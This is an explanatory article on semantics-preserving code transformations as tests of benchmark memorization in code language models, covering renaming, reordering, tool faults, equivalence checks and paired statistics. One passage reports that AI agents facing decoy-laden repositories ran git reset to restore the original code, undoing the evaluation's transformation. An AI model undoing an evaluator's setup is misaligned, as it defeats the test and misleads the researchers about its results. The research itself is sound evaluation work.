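# Semantics-preserving code transformations as tests of code memorization

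## What a code transformation test is and what it assumes

A code transformation test compares how well a language model does on a programming task before and after the task's code undergoes a semantics-preserving transformation. Such a transformation changes a program's text but keeps its behaviour the same on every input that matters. For example, it may rename variables, swap two statements that do not depend on each other, or replace one kind of loop with another. Researchers can use these tests to look for memorization, on the assumption that a model that succeeds only with the original wording was probably trained on it.

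Take a short Python function. Its author wanted the average of all the values above a threshold.

```python
def average_above(values, threshold):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for value in values:
        if value > threshold:
            total += value
            count += 1
    return total / len(values)
```

The last line has a bug. It divides by the length of the whole list instead of by `count`. For the values 1, 5 and 9 and a threshold of 4, the function returns about 4.67 instead of 7. The next version differs only in its identifiers, the names a programmer chooses for functions, variables and the like. Each old name has one new name, which replaces it everywhere (consistent renaming).

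```python
def f(a, b):
    c = 0
    d = 0
    for e in a:
        if e > b:
            c += e
            d += 1
    return c / len(a)
```

Both versions contain the same bug and return the same number for the same list and threshold. Suppose a model is scored as repairing the first version but not the second. `average_above` and its fix may have been in the training data, but there are other possible explanations. The renaming also removed the only statement of what the function was for. Without it, dividing a sum by the length of a list looks reasonable, and the unused counter `d` is the only remaining hint of the bug. The model may also do badly with one-letter names on any task, or it may have repaired the second version correctly and been marked wrong by a grader that expected the old names.

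### How benchmarks are scored and how they leak

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way to mark the answers. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a standard benchmark of 974 short Python tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve. The model reads a description and writes a function. A script then runs unit tests, which call the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The score is the share of tasks whose tests all pass. Some benchmarks give the model a faulty program and test its repair. Others compare the model's text with a reference solution, the benchmark's human-written answer to the task.

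Most of these tasks are public on the internet, often with their solutions, and developers train code models on text from the same places, especially public GitHub repositories. A task gets into the training data when someone uploads their answers or copies the benchmark into a project, and sometimes the model's developers add it themselves. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) list APPS and CodeContest, two collections of programming problems, among the training data of the code model StarCoder, and they also tested StarCoder on APPS. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data.

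High scores on public problems are hard to interpret. In *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022), Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex 115 Python problems from a popular competition site. Codex solved 96% of them without any worked examples in the prompt. That score could reflect skill, or Codex may have trained on answers that other people had posted over the years.

Anyone with the training data could search it for the problems. Outsiders usually can't, because developers withhold the details of the data for commercial or privacy reasons, as Djiré and colleagues note. *TRACER* (2026), a framework for detecting contamination in code models, divides earlier methods into those that search the training data directly and those that infer contamination from the model's behaviour. According to *TRACER*, the behavioural methods often have difficulty distinguishing contamination from generalization,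 which means success on new cases through patterns learned from old ones. A transformation test done without access to the training data is a behavioural method, so it has the same difficulty.

### Memorization and brittleness

Memorization here means better performance on a task because that task or its solution was in the model's training data. Brittleness means worse performance after a change that should not matter, whether or not the model has seen the original. A brittle model can show a large drop (the score on the original tasks minus the score on the transformed ones) even on problems too new to have been in its training data.

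The literature also uses "memorization" in a narrower sense, to mean verbatim recall. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) count a string as memorized if it appears in the training data, some prompt makes the model produce it, and it is long enough to rule out stock phrases. They drew 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, an open model with public training data, and found over 40,125 distinct snippets that matched the training data exactly. Strings that occurred more often in training also appeared more often in the output. But of the 381 snippets they sorted by hand, 277 contained documentation such as licence notices, and 239 contained program logic (many had both). Reciting a licence doesn't raise a benchmark score, so the number of recited strings is a poor measure of how much contamination has inflated the score.

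A model can also reproduce the idea of a solution in different code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave models the opening lines of functions from their training data and let them write the rest. They then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs each. Their definition has three conditions:

- the two versions behave alike on at least 80% of the inputs;
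- their texts overlap little;
- a reference model, as similar as possible but without the training on that data, does not produce a matching function.

The test includes a comparison with a reference model because any competent model will write a working sort function, whether or not it trained on yours. Across four open models and five programming languages, 0.3 to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. Meeus and colleagues had selected the functions because they contained logic worth protecting, so the rate for ordinary code may differ.

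This makes a *small* drop harder to interpret. Renaming disrupts memory that depends on the original wording, but it might leave memory of how a solution works intact, in which case a contaminated model would pass the test. Meeus and colleagues did not change the prompts, so their results show that such memory exists but not how often it survives a rewritten prompt.

The reverse of a transformation test keeps the wording close to the original and changes what the program must do. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) alter one piece of logic in a reference solution, write a new task description to match, and check whether the model still gives the old answer. Their index multiplies the similarity of the new answers to the old solutions by the relative fall in accuracy. They note that a high value does not establish that the original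 task was in the training data, since a model can fail to adapt for other reasons. The same caution applies to transformation tests, where the wording changes and the task stays the same.

### From a lower score to a claim about memory

Written out in full, the argument behind a transformation test has more steps than its users usually state.

1. The transformed task is the same task as the original.
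2. Without any exposure to the original, the model would find the two versions equally hard.
3. The grader treats correct answers to both versions alike.
4. The model scores lower on the transformed version.
5. Therefore exposure to the original had raised its score there.

Only the fourth step is a measurement. The first three are assumptions, and each can fail for a different reason. The conclusion follows if all three hold and the measured difference is too large to be due to chance.

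A transformation meant to preserve behaviour can change it by accident. For example, renaming a function's parameters breaks any call that passes arguments by those names, such as `average_above(values=prices, threshold=4)`. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, renamed only variables local to a function, since renaming anything else might alter what the program does. What counts as the same behaviour is also partly a choice. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) includes inserting print statements among its semantics-preserving changes, which is correct only if printed output doesn't count as part of the program's behaviour.

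Equal difficulty is the weakest premise. It fails when the transformation removes information that an honest solver would use, as removing the name `average_above` did. If the model is brittle, it also fails when all the information remains but in a form the model has rarely seen. Djiré and colleagues use only small changes, which they define as changes a human would ignore or fail to notice. This keeps the difficulty equal for people, but the argument requires equal difficulty for a copy of the model that never trained on the task, and outsiders do not have such a copy.

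Djiré and colleagues call the link between sensitivity and memory a hypothesis, though others often report such results less cautiously. They note that high sensitivity could also come from "knowledge gaps", where the model has not learned enough about the underlying pattern to solve a variant. Models were fairly insensitive on Defects4J, a benchmark of Java bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that these models may be generalizing, but a model that recalls the logic of a fix could produce the same result.

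Simple grading errors can also lower scores on transformed code, even when the model's answer is correct. If the transformation renames `average_above` to `f`, a test script that still calls `average_above` will reject a correct repair. A grader that compares text with the reference line `return total / count` will mark `return c / d` wrong.

### From metamorphic testing to contamination tests

The method is older than language models and began with ordinary software. A tester often has no independent way of knowing the right output. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) named in *Metamorphic Testing*, instead checks that related inputs give suitably related outputs. They give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Nobody can easily confirm that the answer is the shortest, but if every connection runs both ways, the distance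 from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. The tester runs the program in both directions, and if the two distances differ, the program has a bug.

*On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks that read code. The relation it tested was that a model should give the same output for two programs that behave the same way. Three networks, code2vec, code2seq and GGNN, had to predict the name of a Java method from its body. In one case, code2vec correctly predicted `compareTo`, but it predicted `getCount` after the parameter `other` was renamed `var0`. The tests covered six kinds of transformation and about 2.8 million transformed methods, and predictions often changed. Renaming one variable at a time changed 45% of code2vec's predictions, 48% of code2seq's and 33% of GGNN's.

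These percentages include changes from one wrong name to another, so they don't measure drops in accuracy. The networks were wrong more often than right even before the transformations. Across the transformations, GGNN changed its prediction on 2 to 9% of the methods it had named correctly and on 31 to 62% of those it had not. The experiment also matters for detecting contamination, because it shows that predictions can change even when direct memorization of the test methods is an unlikely explanation. Rabin and colleagues trained the networks themselves and tested them on methods from other projects. Code datasets contain many duplicates, however, so some test methods may have had copies in the training data.

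Two years later, *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to models that write code. It used more than 30 transformations of task descriptions, function names, syntax and layout, and scored the models' code with unit tests. Five annotators compared samples of the original and altered prompts, and most of them judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of the pairs. The first premise is in some doubt for the other 10%.

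Altering function names lowered the score of the largest model, CodeGen-16B-mono, from 30.5% to 21.3% on the benchmark HumanEval. On a variant where the prompt already contained half the solution, changing the syntax of that half lowered its score from 54.9% to 15.9%. These drops are partly due to the scoring rule, which counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded on every altered version. For syntax, that meant five random versions of each of six kinds of change. Losses look much smaller when averaged. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) reports mean losses of 0.025 and 0.043 in accuracy or F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when 11 transformations were applied to the test data of programs that look for security flaws.

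Wang and colleagues were studying robustness and interpreted the drops in performance as a lack of it. By then, contamination had become a concern, and researchers began using the same transformations to address it. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Are Neural Networks for Fixing Security Vulnerabilities*, transformed known Java vulnerabilities to avoid overlap between their test set and Codex's training data. De Koning (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair*, built transformed variants of established repair benchmarks to reduce the effects of leakage, and kept the older name "metamorphic testing" for the method. *SrDetection* (2026) detects leakage by comparing a code sample with its rewritten variants, and states that the result depends on the quality and variety of the rewrites.

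Transformation tests can also be read a third way, with stable performance as the main finding. Ahmed and colleagues hid a comparison operator in a piece of code, swapped the two branches of the condition so that `==` had to become `!=`, and checked whether the model filled the gap correctly. When they also renamed the variables, accuracy fell by at most about 1 to 4%. Their test code came from a part of the dataset the models had not trained on, and they concluded that the models had learned something of what code means.

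In one example from *ReCode*, CodeGen-16B-mono correctly completed an MBPP function called `remove_lowercase`, which deletes the lower-case letters from a string. When the name was respelled `removeLowercase`, the model converted the whole string to lower case instead. The prompt still included the description and worked examples, so missing information cannot explain the failure. Wang and colleagues interpret it as brittleness. Under Djiré and colleagues' hypothesis, it would count as evidence of memorization, and CodeGen could have seen the task in training because MBPP had been public since 2021. The two completions alone do not show whether it had.

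## Writing the transformations and checking that they preserve behaviour

A transformation test needs many rewritten programs, so researchers usually automate the rewriting with their own software or someone else's. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) counted 94 different transformations across 28 publications that apply them. Variable renaming appears in 25 of the 28. Twelve publications add dead code, which never runs or has no effect, nine turn `for` loops into `while` loops, and five reorder statements.

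The example function below works out the postage for an order. Its loop skips digital items because they weigh nothing, and an order containing anything fragile costs 5 more.

```python
def shipping_cost(items, country):
    weight = 0
    fragile = False
    for item in items:
        if item["digital"]:
            continue
        weight += item["grams"]
        if item["fragile"]:
            fragile = True
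    rate = RATES[country]
    cost = rate * weight / 1000
    if fragile:
        cost += 5
    return cost
```

### Renaming

Renaming variables removes the author's hints about what each one is for, but leaves the structure, the order of the statements, the numbers and the text strings. It also changes a memorized text in many places at once, since the new name appears everywhere the old one did. Changes to names affect language models because they read code as tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of the field.

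How much harder the task becomes depends on the new names.

| Kind of name | `weight` becomes | What it removes | Difficulty it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | `xq7vd` | The meaning | A rare string to keep track of |
| Single letter | `c` | The meaning | Names that are easy to confuse |
| Synonym | `mass` | The exact wording | Very little |
| Misleading name | `discount` | The meaning | False information to overrule |

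Synonyms keep nearly all the information in the original names, so lost meaning is unlikely to explain a drop in performance. But they also keep the text close to the original, so a model that remembers the original may still recognise it. Misleading names can cause a model to answer wrongly even if it has never seen the task. In some of the publications that Hort and colleagues collected, researchers search adversarially for names that change the model's answer. The size of the drop then depends partly on how hard they searched.

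Plain search and replace is not a safe way to rename. Replacing `fragile` throughout the example would also change the key in `item["fragile"]`, and the function would then look for an entry that no item has. A renaming tool works on the program's structure instead:

1. It parses the file into a syntax tree, in which a variable and a text string are different kinds of node.
2. It resolves scopes, which means working out which definition each use of a name refers to. Two functions can each have a variable called `total`, and these are separate variables.
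3. It sets aside the names it must not touch, such as Python's built-in functions and anything from an external library.
4. It picks a new name for each remaining variable and checks that the name is free wherever it will appear.
5. It writes the new name at the definition and at every use.

In the example, `RATES` comes from an external library, so it stays. Suppose the tool can find and update every call to `shipping_cost`. With numbered names, the result is:

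```python
def f1(v1, v2):
    v3 = 0
    v4 = False
    for v5 in v1:
        if v5["digital"]:
            continue
        v3 += v5["grams"]
        if v5["fragile"]:
            v4 = True
    v6 = RATES[v2]
    v7 = v6 * v3 / 1000
    if v4:
        v7 += 5
    return v7
```

The strings `"digital"`, `"grams"` and `"fragile"` are still there, and most programmers could guess what the function does from them. The tool can't change them without changing the data that other code passes in.

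### Reordering

Reordering statements removes their original order as a cue but leaves every name and line intact. It adds little difficulty, except where it moves a definition far from its use.

*Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the basic rule. Within a basic block, a stretch of code that always runs straight through, two statements can change places if neither depends on the other's data. To apply the rule to a longer piece of code, a tool builds a dependency graph, with one node per statement and an arrow from each statement to those that must come after it. *Automatic Partitioning of Database Applications* (2012) used such a graph to make database programs run faster. It has arrows for several reasons:

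- one statement writes a value that a later one reads;
- one statement reads a value before a later one overwrites it;
- two statements write to the same variable, so the last one must stay last;
- one statement decides whether another runs at all.

A topological sort then orders the statements so that each arrow points from an earlier statement to a later one. At each step, the tool picks at random from the remaining statements whose predecessors it has already placed.

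Treat the loop in the example as a single statement. The lines that set `v3` and `v4` must come before it, because it updates both. The line that computes `v7` needs `v3` from the loop and `v6` from the `RATES` lookup, and the last `if` and the `return` must follow. Nothing forces the lookup to wait for the loop. That leaves eight valid orders, including the original. Here is one of them:

```python
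def f1(v1, v2):
    v6 = RATES[v2]
    v4 = False
    v3 = 0
    for v5 in v1:
        if v5["digital"]:
            continue
        v3 += v5["grams"]
        if v5["fragile"]:
            v4 = True
    v7 = v6 * v3 / 1000
    if v4:
        v7 += 5
    return v7
```

This version behaves differently in one case, when the country is missing from `RATES` and an item has no `grams` entry. The original stops with an error about the item, and the new version with an error about the country. Whether that matters depends on the inputs the test has to cover. A conservative tool would add an arrow between any two statements that can fail, which would leave only two valid orders here.

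The same method works for whole functions and classes. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) samples new orders for the definitions in a file by randomized topological sort. In Python, a function's body runs only when something calls it, so the body can refer to a function defined further down. But Python evaluates default argument values and base classes as soon as it reaches the definition, so these do create arrows.

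### Control flow, expressions and layout

Control-flow changes remove the shape of the code as a cue. A tool can turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swap the branches of an `if` and negate its condition, or turn an `elif` into an `else` with another `if` nested inside it. The names and constants stay. The new difficulty is usually extra bookkeeping, such as a counter or another level of nesting. Changing the loop in the example gives:

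```python
def f1(v1, v2):
    v6 = RATES[v2]
    v4 = False
    v3 = 0
    v8 = 0
    while v8 < len(v1):
        v5 = v1[v8]
        v8 += 1
        if v5["digital"]:
            continue
        v3 += v5["grams"]
        if v5["fragile"]:
            v4 = True
    v7 = v6 * v3 / 1000
    if v4:
        v7 += 5
    return v7
```

`v8 += 1` has to come before the `continue`. If it were at the end of the loop, where many programmers would put it, the first digital item would trigger `continue` and skip the increment, so the loop would never end. A test whose orders contain only physical goods would miss this fault. The new version also uses `len`, so it needs a list or something similar, whereas the original accepts anything it can loop over. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by rewriting loops with an explicit iterator.

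Another of their 14 transformations splits `if A and B` into two nested conditions. If there is an `else`, the tool has to put a copy of it at both levels, because the original `else` runs when either condition fails.

Expression changes are smaller, such as replacing `a < b` with `b > a`, or `x += y` with `x = x + y`. They alter the exact sequence of tokens in one place and add hardly any difficulty, but they can still change behaviour. In Python, if `x` is a list, `x += y` extends it in place, while `x = x + y` makes a new list, so any other variable that refers to the old list won't include the added items. If `a` and `b` are function calls, swapping them also changes which function runs first.

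Restyling replaces the author's spacing, line breaks and similar conventions, and adds almost no difficulty. Removing comments can make the task harder, because a comment may contain the only explanation of what the code should do. A lower score without comments can therefore come from lost information, as it can after renaming. Removing Python's docstrings, the descriptions at the top of functions, can also change behaviour, because a program can read its own docstrings while it runs, for example to print a help page.

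### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can make all these changes at once and restructure the code in ways that no fixed rule covers. Such rewriting removes most textual cues and may leave only the algorithm unchanged. Its effect on the task's difficulty is hard to predict, because the rewrite may make the code harder or easier to follow. If the task is to repair a bug, the rewrite may also fix the bug by accident.

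*CODEMORPH* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 transformations for C/C++, Go, Python, Rust and Java. GPT-4o applies one at a time, starting with the function name and then the variable names. Each prompt specifies the code to change, a template for the change and any limits on it. CodeMorph leaves dependencies between files unchanged so that programs with several files still work, so some recognisable names probably survive.

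After each change, CodeMorph checks that the code still compiles and uses other models to judge whether its meaning has stayed the same. It then scores the code's similarity to the original by averaging two measures, one based on how many characters differ and one from JPlag, a plagiarism detector. CodeMorph discards a change that makes the code more similar to the original. The process stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if similarity falls to 0.2.

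The next transformation comes from one of six categories, chosen at random with a preference for those that recently lowered the similarity. A category with gain g is chosen with probability proportional to exp(g/T), where T is 2. Gains can't exceed 1, so the preference is weak. If one category has a gain of 0.3 and the other five have none, its probability is about 19%, compared with about 17% with no preference.

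Rao and colleagues tested StarCoder on files from The Stack, its own training data. For single missing lines in Python, its accuracy was 80% on the original code, 60% after randomly chosen transformations and 35% after CodeMorph's full procedure. Each figure comes from 20 files. Over all five languages and three lengths of missing code, accuracy fell by an average of 24.67 percentage points. They take this as evidence that CodeMorph mitigates leakage. But they had no comparison files that StarCoder had never seen, so some of the drop may be because the transformations made the code harder to complete. CodeMorph also made some tasks easier by moving a complicated condition into a separate function, so that StarCoder only had to call the function instead of writing the condition.

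*Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model invent transformations and then write programs that carry them out. Anyone can inspect these programs and run them on thousands of files without calling the model again. Hooda and colleagues wanted to challenge clone detectors, which are models that estimate whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and they did not study memorization.

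The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sees five programs and a list of the transformations it has already proposed, and must propose a different one. It then writes 20 candidate implementations. Auto-SPT scores each candidate T on a set of programs x that have unit tests:

R(T) = average over x of A(x, T(x)) × L(x, T(x))

A is 1 if the transformed program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. L is the distance, from 0 to 1, that the clone detector measures between the two versions. A candidate scores well if it changes the code a lot and rarely breaks it.

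This produced 20 new transformations with names like "Modular State Threading with Generator Chaining". The most widely usable one changed 840 of 1,000 programs without making them fail their tests, and the least usable changed only 11. Combinations of the new transformations raised the average distance measured by CodeBERT, one of the detectors, to 0.947. Hand-written versions of four standard transformations reached 0.243, and 20 model-written versions of the same four kinds reached 0.533. Much of the gain therefore came from new kinds of change.

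For standard transformations, the model-written tools were often less reliable or less widely applicable than hand-written ones. The renaming tool from *ReCode* worked on 989 of 1,000 programs, and Auto-SPT's worked on 760. Auto-SPT did better only at converting loops, where its tool worked on 706 programs and the hand-written one on 621. The counts do not distinguish programs that a tool broke from those it left unchanged. When Auto-SPT combines transformations, it therefore tests every result again and drops those that fail.

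### How published transformations fail

Hort and colleagues wanted to reuse existing transformations to improve tools that detect security flaws. They took 39 transformations for C and C++ from four publications and applied them to Devign, a collection of functions from open-source projects. They then read up to 20 transformed functions for each transformation and found that 23 of the 39 had changed the meaning of at least one function.

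Hort and colleagues excluded a transformation after a single error, so the figure does not mean that 59% of transformed functions were wrong. Some of the software was also written for other input, such as whole files, while Devign contains single functions. But anyone who borrows a transformation for a new benchmark faces the same problem. Hort and colleagues checked only 20 functions per transformation, so they may have missed rarer errors in the 16 that passed.

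In one case, the transformation moved the definition of a loop variable `i` inside the first of two loops, so `i` no longer existed in the second loop, which also used it. In another, a renaming tool left the old names in assembly code, low-level instructions that a C programmer can embed in a function.

Other faults are common enough that a tool's author should test for them:

- **Shadowed names.** A variable inside a function can have the same name as one outside it, and then hides it. If a tool renames an inner variable to `rate` while the function also reads an outer `rate`, the function starts using the wrong one.
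- **Reflection.** Programs can look up their own parts by name while running. In Python, `getattr(order, "weight")` fetches an attribute through a text string, so it fails if the tool has renamed the attribute.
- **Names inside strings.** Configuration files, database queries and templates may all contain the old name. A syntax tree shows these as ordinary text.
- **Side effects.** A transformation that writes a condition twice may also run it twice. That does no harm to `x > 0`, but it does if the condition removes an item from a queue.

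The transformations that passed were often the mildest. Only four of the 16 applied to every function in the test set, and they changed spacing, comments and dead code. Most of the others rarely applied. Selecting for correctness can therefore leave a researcher with transformations that barely change what a model might have memorized.

### Checking the result

Mahmud and colleagues use a strict definition of unchanged behaviour. For every input, both versions must return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same visible effects, and either both halt or both run forever. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* requires only that a vulnerable function stays vulnerable and a safe one stays safe. That is enough for a vulnerability-detection benchmark, but a transformation that meets only this requirement might be unusable in a repair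 benchmark that runs the code.

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, as Hooda and colleagues note, so every practical check is partial. Compiling the code takes the least effort. This would catch the missing `i` in C, but in Python a misspelt variable may cause no error until the program reaches that line.

The usual next step is to run the project's own tests. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations at every possible place in three Python projects, one for symbolic mathematics, one for checking database queries and one for labelled arrays. They left the test files unchanged. They tested one transformation at a time, so they could have traced any failure to the transformation responsible. All 42,971 tests across the three projects gave the same results as before.

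They did not rerun the tests on every variant they later used, arguing that if each step preserves behaviour, the whole chain must too. This holds if each transformation is correct on all programs. Passing the tests of three projects is weaker evidence, as they acknowledge, since another project may contain a construct that those three lack. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) discards any LLM-written transformation that changes the behaviour of even one validation program, but this check also happens before the transformation is applied to the final code. It is safest to run the tests on each finished variant as well.

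A transformation for a repair benchmark must preserve the bug, so the test for `average_above`, the faulty averaging function, must still fail in the same way afterwards. If a language model changes the last line to `total / count` during the transformation, the test passes and there is nothing left to repair. A second check is to translate the reference solution into the new names and structure and apply it. All the tests should then pass, which shows that the transformed task still has a solution the grader accepts.

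Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. A bounded model checker checks every input up to a chosen size, such as all orders with at most four items, for one on which the two versions differ. This suits short, self-contained functions, but code that uses large libraries or the network usually has too many possible states to check. A mathematical proof covers every program a transformation could be applied to. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng et al., 2025) cites such a proof for control-flow flattening, a heavy form of obfuscation, in the verified C compiler CompCert, but people are unlikely to write one for each renaming script.

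Many code samples, including most of The Stack, have no tests. CodeMorph instead used a vote among GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at least two had to judge the versions equivalent. Rao and colleagues then checked all the results by hand. They found four wrong samples among the 20 in Java, and between zero and three errors in each of the other languages. They describe this as high accuracy, and one or two further attempts generally fixed the errors. But without the manual review, a fifth of the Java samples would not have been equivalent to the originals. Manual review is slow, and people also miss errors such as a changed evaluation order.

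### Whether transformed code has to look natural

A transformation can preserve behaviour and still produce code that no programmer would write. Researchers disagree about whether a memorization test should include such transformations.

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) argues that unnatural code causes false alarms, because a repair system may fail on programs that would never occur in practice. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues accept this argument in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026). Their tool, CodeCocoon, uses only transformations that people had rated as natural, and renames variables using synonyms and acronyms that suit the context.

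Hooda and colleagues, by contrast, consider renaming and swapping independent statements weak, and favour strong, varied changes to a program's structure. Rao and colleagues similarly consider single changes weak. When they applied each of their 26 transformations separately to one Python file and one Go file, StarCoder still completed 94.3% of the tasks correctly.

If the changes in a memorization test are too mild, a contaminated model may recognise the task and keep its high score, but if they are too strange, a model may fail only because the style is unfamiliar. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* provides evidence that unfamiliarity affects performance. When the training data received the same transformation as the test data, the models regained 69.0% of the lost performance on one dataset and 66.2% on another. Training with a different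 transformation did not help.

Very strange code can also defeat the test by leading AI agents to undo the transformation. Some of the transformations in *A Jagged Frontier* insert decoys, unused pieces of code that contain words from the bug report. When there were too many, the agents often noticed that something was wrong and restored the repository to its earlier state, for instance with `git reset`, so they were working on the original code again. Mahmud and colleagues therefore limited the number of files with decoys.

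Naturalness is hard to measure. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* uses cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each token on average, and reports that its transformations do not make the code less natural by this measure. But if the model has memorized the original code, that code's cross-entropy will be unusually low, and almost any change will raise it and make the code appear less natural. Human ratings avoid this problem but take much longer to collect.

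Natural changes matter most when a researcher has only the contaminated benchmark, because nothing else limits the effect of an unfamiliar style. If the researcher also has tasks that the model has never seen, they can apply the same unnatural transformation to both sets and measure how much of the drop in score the style causes by itself.

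## Measuring the drop in performance

After the transformed tasks pass their checks, the model attempts the original and transformed versions of each task. The prompt, model settings, time limit and grading stay the same, so only the code differs. This paired design compares two versions of the same task rather than different tasks, some of which may be harder.

### Attempts, versions and tasks

One attempt per version is too few, because language models choose their output partly at random. Two runs of one model can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two models, according to *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, makes the answers steadier but can change the average score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it and recommends averaging several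 attempts.

One transformed version per task is also too few, since a tool that picks names at random may pick unusually confusing ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, reports tests of seven open models on multiple-choice questions, each reworded 20 ways. The expected deviation in accuracy for a new wording was 10 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the number of attempts is fixed, spreading them over several versions is better than repeating a single one.

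The transformed score should be the average over these versions. *ReCode* instead required success on all of them, and found that the drop grew as more versions were added. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing the original and, independently, each of five transformed versions. It would pass all five only 59% of the time, so its score would appear to drop by 31 points even though the transformed versions are no harder.

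For task i, let o_i be the share of successful attempts on the original and t_i the share on the transformed versions. With n tasks, the mean paired difference is:

D = (1/n) × Σ (o_i − t_i)

Here is a constructed example with eight tasks. The model makes ten attempts at each original, and two at each of five random versions.

| Task | Original | Transformed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
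| A | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 50 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| D | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| E | 50% | 60% | −10 |
| F | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| G | 10% | 20% | −10 |
| H | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Mean | 52.5% | 42.5% | 10 |

The mean drop is 10 points, but without task B it would be only 4.3. A bootstrap shows how much the result depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark:

1. Draw eight tasks at random from the table, putting each one back before the next draw. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
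2. Compute the mean drop for the tasks drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% interval.

In this example, the interval runs from about −3 to 25 points, so eight tasks are not enough to show a drop.

The standard error measures how much D would typically vary from one set of tasks to another. Miller gives the formula for paired data, in which d_i = o_i − t_i:

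SE = √( Σ (d_i − D)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The paired formula gives 7.3 points here. Treating the two columns as scores on unrelated sets of tasks would give 17.8, because differences in difficulty between tasks would count as noise. To use the paired formula, a researcher has to record which results belong to the same task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) did not link its results across conditions, so one of its comparisons relied on the averages of three runs instead of 5,000 individual problems.

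The bootstrap draws whole tasks because versions of the same task are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases for the same reason. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* made 1,098 transformed versions from 220 bugs, so the number of independent units is at most 220. Tasks from the same project may also be related, in which case drawing whole projects is safer. When Miller accounted for related questions in a reading benchmark, the standard error tripled.

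### Absolute and relative drops

D is an absolute drop, in percentage points. Dividing it by the original score gives the relative drop, the share of its successes that the model lost. The two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders, as in these *ReCode* scores for HumanEval with altered function names under the worst-case rule.

| Model | Original | Transformed | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
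|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 30.5% | 21.3% | 9.2 points | 30% |
| InCoder-1B | 10.4% | 5.5% | 4.9 points | 47% |

CodeGen lost nearly twice as many points, but InCoder lost a larger share of its successes.

Whether the absolute or relative drop is the fairer measure depends on how the transformation causes failures. If it makes every successful attempt fail with the same probability, strong and weak models have the same relative drop, but strong models have a larger absolute drop. If it removes points that memorization had added equally to both models' scores, the absolute drops are the same, but the weaker model has a larger relative drop. Researchers rarely know which case is closer to the truth, so they should publish the scores from before and after the transformation. Relative drops are also unstable at low scores. On 100 tasks, a single task may account for a fall from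 2% to 1%, which is a relative drop of 50%.

### Selecting tasks by their original score

Selecting only tasks that the model solved with the original code produces a drop even if the transformation has no effect. De Koning and colleagues, for instance, analyse only bugs that the model repaired in at least one of ten prompts with the original code. A study may select tasks this way because a task that the model never solves cannot show a drop.

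Suppose a task has the same true success rate p in both versions, and the model makes ten attempts at each. All ten original attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^10, so the task stays in the analysis with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. Before any selection, the expected original score is p. The cases that drop out all have a score of zero and add nothing to this average, so:

p = (1 − (1 − p)^10) × (expected original score, given at least one success)

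Rearranging gives:

expected original score, given at least one success = p / (1 − (1 − p)^10)

The transformed attempts played no part in the selection, so their expected score is still p. The difference is a false drop.

| True success rate p | Chance of staying in | Expected original score | False drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10.5% | 9.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 65% | 15.4% | 5.4 |
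| 30% | 97% | 30.9% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50.0% | under 0.1 |

The error is largest for weak models, which have more tasks with a low p. It is also larger with fewer attempts. With only one attempt per version, every remaining task has an original score of 100%, so tasks with a true rate of 70% show a false drop of 30 points on average.

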